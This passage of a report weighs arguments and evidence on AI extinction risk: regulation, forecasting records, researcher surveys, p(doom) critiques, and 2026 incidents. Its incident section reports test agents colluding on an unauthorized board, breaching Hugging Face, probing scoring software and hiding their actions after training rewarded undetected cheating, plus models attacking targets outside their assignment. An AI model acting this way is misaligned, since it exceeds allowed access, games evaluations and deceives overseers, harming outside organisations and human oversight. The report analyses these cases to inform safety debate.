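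Opponents of regulation have threatened rules on present harms and rules on catastrophic risk together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also made developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have blocked rules on deepfakes as well as rules on catastrophic risk. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

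A list of laws can't show what legislators would have done without the warnings. Evidence that the warnings displaced work on present harms might include a committee dropping a hearing on face recognition to hold one on superintelligence, or a sponsor saying that legislators had set aside a discrimination bill in favor of SB 53.

### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear extinction think that present harms get too much of the attention. Both sides have had reason to complain about international summits. At Bletchley in 2023, three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth concerned effects on society. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave much more time to work, culture and public services, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity".

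Price makes a philosophical version of this complaint, based on a rule he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He thinks *Nature*'s editors couldn't possibly have been certain enough to dismiss the danger.

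One objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone stop any project by imagining a large enough catastrophe. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. His reply depends on how reliable those estimates are, which the critics dispute. His rule also covers only when a risk deserves serious thought, not how to divide a budget. Money spent on a remote danger is wasted if nobody knows how to reduce it, while police departments already know how to reduce wrongful arrests. In 2024, for example, Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit by agreeing not to arrest people solely because of a face-recognition match.

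Price thinks responsible regulation has to deal with both present harms and the risks described in the warnings, and he calls the recent polarization "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

### Remedies for both

Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Audits, legal liability and incident reports are the most obvious measures that would serve both aims. An outside auditor with access to a company's models could check for both racial bias and dangerous abilities, and a regulator that receives reports of small failures may notice a pattern before a large failure occurs.

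How much the two sides share depends on how a law defines an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a wrongful arrest like Williams's wouldn't count. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. A reporting system built on that definition would serve both sides.

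Liability does more to prevent present harms than catastrophes. A company that might have to pay damages has a reason to prevent wrongful arrests, but it has much less additional reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Audits also need different tests for different dangers. An auditor can find bias by comparing error rates between groups of people, but that comparison wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

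Some measures against future dangers could worsen present harms, and vice versa. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) warns that the rules industry leaders propose against rogue AI would further cement those leaders' power, which would worsen one of the harms on DAIR's list. Publishing a model lets independent researchers examine it for bias without asking permission, but its developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to help people make weapons.

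## How forecasts on both sides have fared

Each side often cites the other's failed predictions. Critics of the warnings point to the founders of the field who promised human-level machines by 1980, while people who expect powerful AI point to the experts who said computers would never do things they now do every day. Siegel's prediction about talking computers is now another example of the second kind.

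The table lists eight well-known claims, each judged by its wording. The first four come from people who expected rapid progress and the last four from sceptics.

| Source | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, *The Shape of Automation*, 1965 | Machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do | False |
| Marvin Minsky, *Life* magazine, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years" | False, though Minsky later said he was misquoted |
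| Geoffrey Hinton, talk in Toronto, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years" | False, except on some narrow tasks |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI takes over all the coding at a leading company by March 2027 | Not due yet |
| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, paper on machine translation, 1960 | "No existing or imaginable program" can work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen" | False |
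| Hubert Dreyfus, RAND paper, 1965 | No chess program can play "even amateur chess" | Roughly true then, false by 1967 |
| Yann LeCun, podcast, January 2022 | A machine trained on text is "never gonna learn" that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | False, judging by the answers models give |
| Gary Marcus, essay in *Nautilus*, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | False if it meant that progress would stop, but it gave no date or measure |

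Several of these claims are better or worse than people remember. Dreyfus was describing the programs of 1965 when he made the remarks that gave him a reputation for saying computers could never play chess. In 1967 the MIT program Mac Hack beat him. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but he also said it might take ten years. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading scans.

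Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge about the world, and he thought giving it one was a fantasy. In his example, a boy finds his toy box in a pen, and readers think of a playpen because they know that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. He was right that translation requires such knowledge but wrong to think a program couldn't get it, since LLMs pick up much of it from text. LeCun made a similar mistake sixty years later when he assumed that no text contains the facts about tables. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but he would then need a different test.

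*AI 2027* graded its own scenario in February 2026. It estimated that progress, where it could be measured, had run at about 65% of the pace described. At that rate, the 23 months it had forecast from publication to fully automated coding would become about 35, moving the date to early 2028.

### How picking examples biases the table

A few failed forecasts from each side don't show which side is wrong more often. If each side had made 200 public forecasts, and one got 10% wrong and the other 40%, there would be 20 failures on one side and 80 on the other, so a critic could easily quote four from either. People also repeat forecasts because they failed spectacularly. Hardly anyone quotes ALPAC's correct judgement in 1966 that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

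The wording of a forecast also affects whether it can be scored. A prediction that something will happen within twenty years can be judged after twenty years, but a prediction that it will never happen can be proved wrong but not right. A dated extinction warning can also only appear in such a table as a failure, because nobody would be left to record that it came true.

Simon, Minsky and Hinton predicted what machines would be able to do, not whether machines would kill anyone. Their failed forecasts are a reason to doubt confident dates, but they aren't evidence about how a powerful machine would behave.

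A fairer comparison requires people to answer the same questions in advance, and someone to count every answer.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-term questions) and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first answered alone, then debated within their own group, and finally debated in mixed groups. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

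By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
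| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both badly underestimated AI. When a forecast event happens, one common penalty is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave it. A 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25, and the maximum is 1. On the olympiad, the penalty is 0.84 for the experts' forecast and 0.95 for the superforecasters'.

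The superforecasters and experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster was less accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

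The tournament also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), give the spread of answers:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The superforecasters were less worried about extinction and more wrong about AI, but the two tables together are weak evidence that they should have been more worried. When the institute compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. The four AI questions also overlap heavily, since the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models decided all of them. Someone who foresaw that improvement was right about what machines could do, which is only the first step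 in the argument for extinction.

The people who did best on the resolved questions were no less worried than the others, so the same result counts against critics who say the best forecasters aren't worried.

Participants in the tournament were paid to argue for months, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. According to its summary of that study, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the gap came from broader differences in how they expected the world to change, which benchmark results were unlikely to settle. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and the experts put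 it at 9%.

### What surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists. The dates below are when respondents as a group gave a 50% chance to each event. The last column is the median probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

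| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation automatable | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every job should give similar dates, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the latest survey the dates are 56 years apart. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper, reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. The earlier date usually makes the headlines. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022)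 acknowledges that leaving the automation question out of the headline figure biased that figure.

Wording also affects the answers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, gives a median probability of 5% for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. Other respondents answered a narrower question, about people's inability to control AI causing it, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, but the added detail presumably made it easier to imagine.

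A low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply. In the 2024 survey, 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among those invited would be about 34%. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

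The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme case of self-selection. Before the discussion began, they answered an adapted version of the survey's question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer fell in the 40–60% range.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with the literature on AI safety were also the least concerned. They may be less concerned because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have read the literature because they already found the arguments unconvincing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers, but models trained on text that discusses these surveys hardly provide independent evidence.

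The surveys' forecasts have been reasonably accurate where they can be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 researchers expected AI to match people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots arguably did both slightly earlier than forecast.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. To meet the demanding definition of AGI, AI would have to beat nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. On the narrower question of when AI will complete eight-hour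 programming tasks 80% of the time, the median was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts.

Even careful organizations can misreport such numbers. The panel's first report said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say that the scenario matched events. If every expert were certain that a quarter of the panel would say so, the forecast would be 25%, no matter how unlikely they each thought the scenario was. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

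### The case against p(doom)

The best-known probabilities come from individuals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several people's p(doom). AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99% and Elon Musk says about 20%, while Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 10% and 25%. Hinton says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

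These figures may not refer to the same event. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on a forum for people concerned about existential risk, points out that p(doom) can mean the chance that AI kills us within ten years, within two hundred, or soon after someone builds a superintelligent system. It is also unclear whether the estimate allows for efforts to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure a rocket would deflect it, the probability of impact would be nearly zero, even though cancelling the rocket would be disastrous.

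Narayanan and Kapoor object that no method could produce a reliable probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no comparable set of past events exists for extinction from AI. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution provide very little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Physicists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilization, though they have never seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a theory that relates size to frequency. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and a good record at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict extinction from AI.

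Even a long record of forecasts might not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so could exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, and they conclude that the exaggeration is undetectable in practice.

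That number applies if the two forecast different events, so luck affects each separately. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned a rare event. So researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers, though not from 38 questions. They still couldn't be sure the habit carried over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give two reasons the estimates may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, after Hubinger's estimate made p(doom) famous, and said the newer numbers were no more rigorous. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises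 the institute's expert panel.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, objects to the focus on extinction as well as to putting a probability on it. It notes that RAND's researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, though hundreds of millions of people might still die. A government that cared only about extinction would ignore those deaths. The essay recommends tracing particular routes to a catastrophe and looking for places to block them. Talking Points Memo suggests a scenario that would be a good candidate for this approach, in which an AI system takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks the operators out.

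Big Technology's Alex Kantrowitz calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" but thinks it would be unwise to dismiss the fears entirely. His position is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weight the fears deserve.

### Deciding without a number

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that people who avoid probabilities make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both statements are about the future, and the second is a prediction about the same unprecedented event. A commenter on their essay made a similar point, that uncertainty applies to both sides.

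The reply cites forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. Between December 2021 and February 2022, newspapers published confident articles on whether Russia would invade, and some were wrong. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters' numbers were easier to compare and update than the articles. But wars between neighbouring countries have happened many times, so this success is weak evidence that forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction.

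Giving forecasts as numbers also makes it possible to catch mistakes that words like "very unlikely" and "unlikely" would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic can't consistently raise the extinction estimate above one in ten thousand, because 1% of anything higher is more than one in a million. In the reply's own illustration, such a sceptic moves to one in a thousand, which breaks this rule.

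A partial solution is to forecast smaller disasters, because people would be alive afterwards to check the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting accuracy. In it, AI systems predict the chance that AI will cause various losses, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Accurate forecasts of the smaller losses would be better evidence that forecasts of the larger ones are reliable if both had similar causes, which is uncertain.

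How much the number matters depends on the decision. Imagine that a government could pause the most advanced AI research. The pause would delay new medicines and so cost 2 million lives, but it would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Both figures are invented. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × 0.1 × *p*

where *p* is the probability of extinction without the pause. The table uses estimates from the tournament and surveys, treating them all as probabilities of extinction although some include disempowerment:

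| Source of the estimate | *p* | Expected lives saved | Is the pause worth 2 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm sceptic (invented) | 0.0001% | 800 | No |
| Sceptical group in the 22-person study | 0.12% | 960,000 | No |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 3 million | Yes |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 3% | 24 million | Yes |
| AI researchers in 2024, median | 10% | 80 million | Yes |

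The answer changes at 0.25%, which lies between the estimates of two groups that both consider extinction very unlikely. It is just as sensitive to the other invented figures. If the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk, *p* would have to exceed 2.5% to justify it. If restricting AI increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a higher *p* would strengthen the case against the pause.

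A government that refuses to estimate *p* still has to decide whether to pause. If it rejects the pause because it would lead to too many deaths, it acts as if *p* multiplied by the share of the risk the pause would remove is less than 0.025%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government owes people a better justification for such a large sacrifice than somebody's guess. That is a good reason to be slow to adopt policies that require large sacrifices, but a guess that the risk is tiny is no better supported.

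The case for cheap measures depends much less on the estimated probability. If outside audits removed a tenth of the risk at a cost equivalent to 8,000 lives, they would be worthwhile at any probability above one in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for such policies, which make sense across a wide range of estimates. But if the true risk were 10%, the audits would reduce it only to 9%.

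## What the incidents and independent tests of 2026 show

Some of the claims that critics called hype in 2026 were about things outsiders could examine, unlike forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check in time to learn from the result. Anthropic said one of its models was dangerously good at finding security flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. At the end of November, rumours spread that AI had cracked the encryption protecting the internet.

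### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations that maintain important software so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

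Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but that is a small sample out of thousands.

Gary Marcus thought the announcement was overblown for three reasons. Anthropic had run its demonstration against Firefox without some of the browser's normal defences, much smaller models could find some of the same flaws, and Mythos's general abilities were close to the existing trend. He thought the model showed a need for better regulation and defences, but was not the immediate threat the coverage suggested. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the announcement fear-based marketing and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then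 selling them a shelter.

AISLE, a security company, gave eight smaller models the piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicized, and all eight found it. Their task was much easier than that of Mythos, which had searched whole programs, so the result undermines the claims about Mythos less than it might seem to.

The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI, ran its own tests that month. Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute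 therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same exercise in 2 of 10 attempts.

The people who had to repair the flaws could check them directly. In one Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. It said it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had little to gain by announcing so many flaws in its own browser.

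Anthropic's claim about what the model could do was therefore largely accurate, and Marcus was right that it didn't establish what would happen to well-defended targets. Altman's charge that Anthropic was engaged in marketing now looks the weakest of the three, because in September OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Either OpenAI was marketing its model in the same way, or both companies were responding to the same problem.

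### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

METR, the testing group, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them, or 58%, joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from the agents' records. What a model writes about its reasons is useful evidence,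 but it may not fully explain its behaviour.

Some commentators blamed the incident on bad security. TechCentral.ie called the incident a simulation of thought that copied hacker games, and asked why OpenAI had not physically disconnected the test from the internet. According to the podcaster Liron Shapira, who debated him, the cybersecurity expert Zack Korman regards the year's incidents as a rough patch and not the first battle between AI and humanity.

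An essay in Breakthrough Journal gives a more detailed explanation. During training, undetected cheating had earned rewards, which encouraged cheating and concealment. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured environment, and deliberately turned off safeguards it uses in its products. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

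People who issue extinction warnings can accept nearly all of this. The second premise of their argument is that training may give a system aims nobody intended, and rewarding undetected cheating is one way that could happen. Without being asked, the agents also cooperated, gathered information and hid what they had done, because doing so was useful. None of that requires volition in a sense that Breakthrough Journal would object to, as explained in the earlier discussion of goals.

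Bad security explains why the attack succeeded, but not why the agents attempted it. The two readings differ on how much of the attempt was due to the unusual test and how much to a tendency the agents would show elsewhere.

One way to find out whether the impossible tasks caused the attacks would be to rerun the test in a secure simulation and give half the agents tasks they can solve. If only the agents with impossible tasks attack outside systems, the test's design was mostly the cause. If many agents with solvable tasks also attack, even after clear instructions to stay within bounds, the agents have a more general tendency that better-designed tasks would not remove.

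TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra without OpenAI's filters for hacking requests. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models faced the same set-up, the set-up can't explain the difference.

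But completing an attack requires skill as well as an inclination to attack. Suppose both models tried in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts while Sol succeeded in 16%. That would produce almost exactly the institute's figures, even though neither model was more inclined to attack. Counting attempts as well as successes would distinguish a difference in skill from a difference in inclination.

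Models at other companies have behaved similarly, which is further evidence that a single badly run test was not to blame. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. By December, Google and Meta had also reported models doing things in tests that developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. These cases are not fully independent, though, since the companies train and test their models in similar ways.

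Breakthrough Journal's best argument is that every prominent incident involved models in conditions meant to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour by released products with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes. The argument would fail if ordinary products began attacking outside systems while their safeguards were on. It is already incomplete, because Hugging Face was a real company that was not part of the test. Developers also use their most capable models internally before release, so safeguards in the finished product can't prevent every accident.

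### The encryption scare

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, which protects banking and websites, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could find them, but nobody has built one. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

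Anthropic privately showed new results about lattices to several cryptographers on 16 November 2026. Ten days later, *Nature* speculated about a potentially devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*. On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. A rumour then spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, the widely used version with 2,048-bit numbers. *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, in The Straits Times, reports that Elon Musk said he had heard this "from a few people", though no company had claimed it.

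Anthropic published four papers the next day. One described a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice encryption. None of the four was about RSA. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems, though they lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards.

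CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why a faster method can be useless in practice. The attack is *asymptotically* faster, meaning that it needs fewer steps than older methods once the problem is large enough. If *n* measures the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Older methods grow exponentially. Here is an illustration with invented constants:

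| *n* | Older method: 2^(*n*/2) steps | New method: 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

The new method wins easily in the last row and loses badly in the first. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use *n* = 256 and become more secure by adding components, so they never reach the sizes at which the new method wins. CIRG estimated that attacking even their weakest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 (a 302-digit number) quantum operations. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical.

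Outside experts agreed that the results posed no immediate practical danger. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) told organizations using the standards to do nothing for now, since they were more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change. The mathematics was less settled. Anthropic had published its proofs in Lean, so a computer could confirm that they followed from the formal statements. But according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), only AI models had checked that those statements matched the papers, and no independent mathematician had yet verified the proofs.

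### The government's warning

On 2 December, the NSA, America's code-making and code-breaking agency, said in a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged everyone else to move as soon as possible.

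Anthropic's papers can't explain this advice, because the government and the companies were telling people to adopt the same standards that the papers had made Anthropic less confident about. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's research. The NSA mentioned several companies and did not change its recommendation of the lattice standards. In its guidance, the agency told operators to remove some older methods but did not describe them as broken.

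Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested that there was another discovery. According to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*, he wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" important that he couldn't fully describe. Asked what was affected, he replied that people should assume it was anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another older method. Prince may be telling the truth, but he isn't a disinterested witness, because Cloudflare signed the companies' statement and sells security services.

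A more ordinary reason could explain at least the timing of the NSA's December reminder. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. By 4 December, nobody had published evidence that AI had broken RSA or any other encryption standard in use, and outsiders couldn't confirm or rule out the discovery Prince mentioned.

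The advice to switch is sensible either way, because attackers can collect encrypted messages now and read them later if they get a quantum computer, and past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 15 years. A consultant quoted in The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026) estimates the cost at 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years.

### Whether the encryption story was hype

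Hours before Anthropic published, when people were already guessing that the subject was lattices, Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called it "a complete NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason". He was just as dismissive after the papers came out, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The rumour about RSA was hype in this report's sense, because people spread it without evidence. But Anthropic's announcement was restrained, and most of the exaggeration came from other people.

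Anthropic deserves some blame for how it handled the release. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why "random folks like me" had been left to reassure people that cryptocurrencies weren't affected. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a result with no immediate consequences secret for so long. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours. The rise shows at most that investors like the idea of a model that can break codes. It is weak evidence on whether extinction warnings sell shares, and Anthropic contradicted the rumours soon afterwards.

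"Nothingburger" also understates what AI has done in cryptography. In July, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had improved the known attacks on HAWK, a digital signature design that NIST was considering as a standard. According to the security company Keyfactor, the attack effectively halved the length of the secret key, and HAWK's designers withdrew the design. Halving a 128-bit key cuts the number of possible keys from 2^128 to 2^64, about 18 billion billion, which a well-funded attacker could search. HAWK wasn't yet protecting anything important, so nobody was in danger. But its designers had strong reasons to defend their work, so their withdrawal is much better evidence that the attack was serious than Anthropic's own announcement.

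Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told reporters that it would be "a miracle" if all current cryptography survived AI unscathed. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

### From these cases to extinction

The tests of Mythos and the attack on HAWK support the warnings' first premise, that machines may come to outperform people at most tasks, but only for skills such as hacking and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. The Hugging Face attack supports the second premise and shows that a leading company's safeguards failed against agents nobody considers superintelligent. The attack offers much less support for the fourth premise, that people may be unable to stop such a system, because OpenAI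 stopped the agents once it knew about them.

None of the cases bears directly on whether a hostile system could kill everyone. A hundred more break-ins would be good evidence that companies can't contain their agents, but they wouldn't help much in judging whether anyone could survive without electricity or defeat an engineered disease. The cases also don't show whether the agents wanted anything or understood that their attacks were wrong. METR could infer, without settling either question, that the agents were targeting the scoring system.

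Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who slowed the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, sees no point in discussing the step to superintelligence. Shapira recounts telling him that security measures work to some degree against current systems but shouldn't be expected to contain a superintelligent one. Hutchins replied that people can credit an imaginary system with any ability they need to win the argument. His objection is a fair demand for evidence about future systems, but it doesn't apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose messages investigators could read.

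Breakthrough Journal's comparison with test flights has a similar limit. Test flights make airliners safer because airlines then fly the design that was tested. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so each round of tests gives only indirect evidence about the next model.
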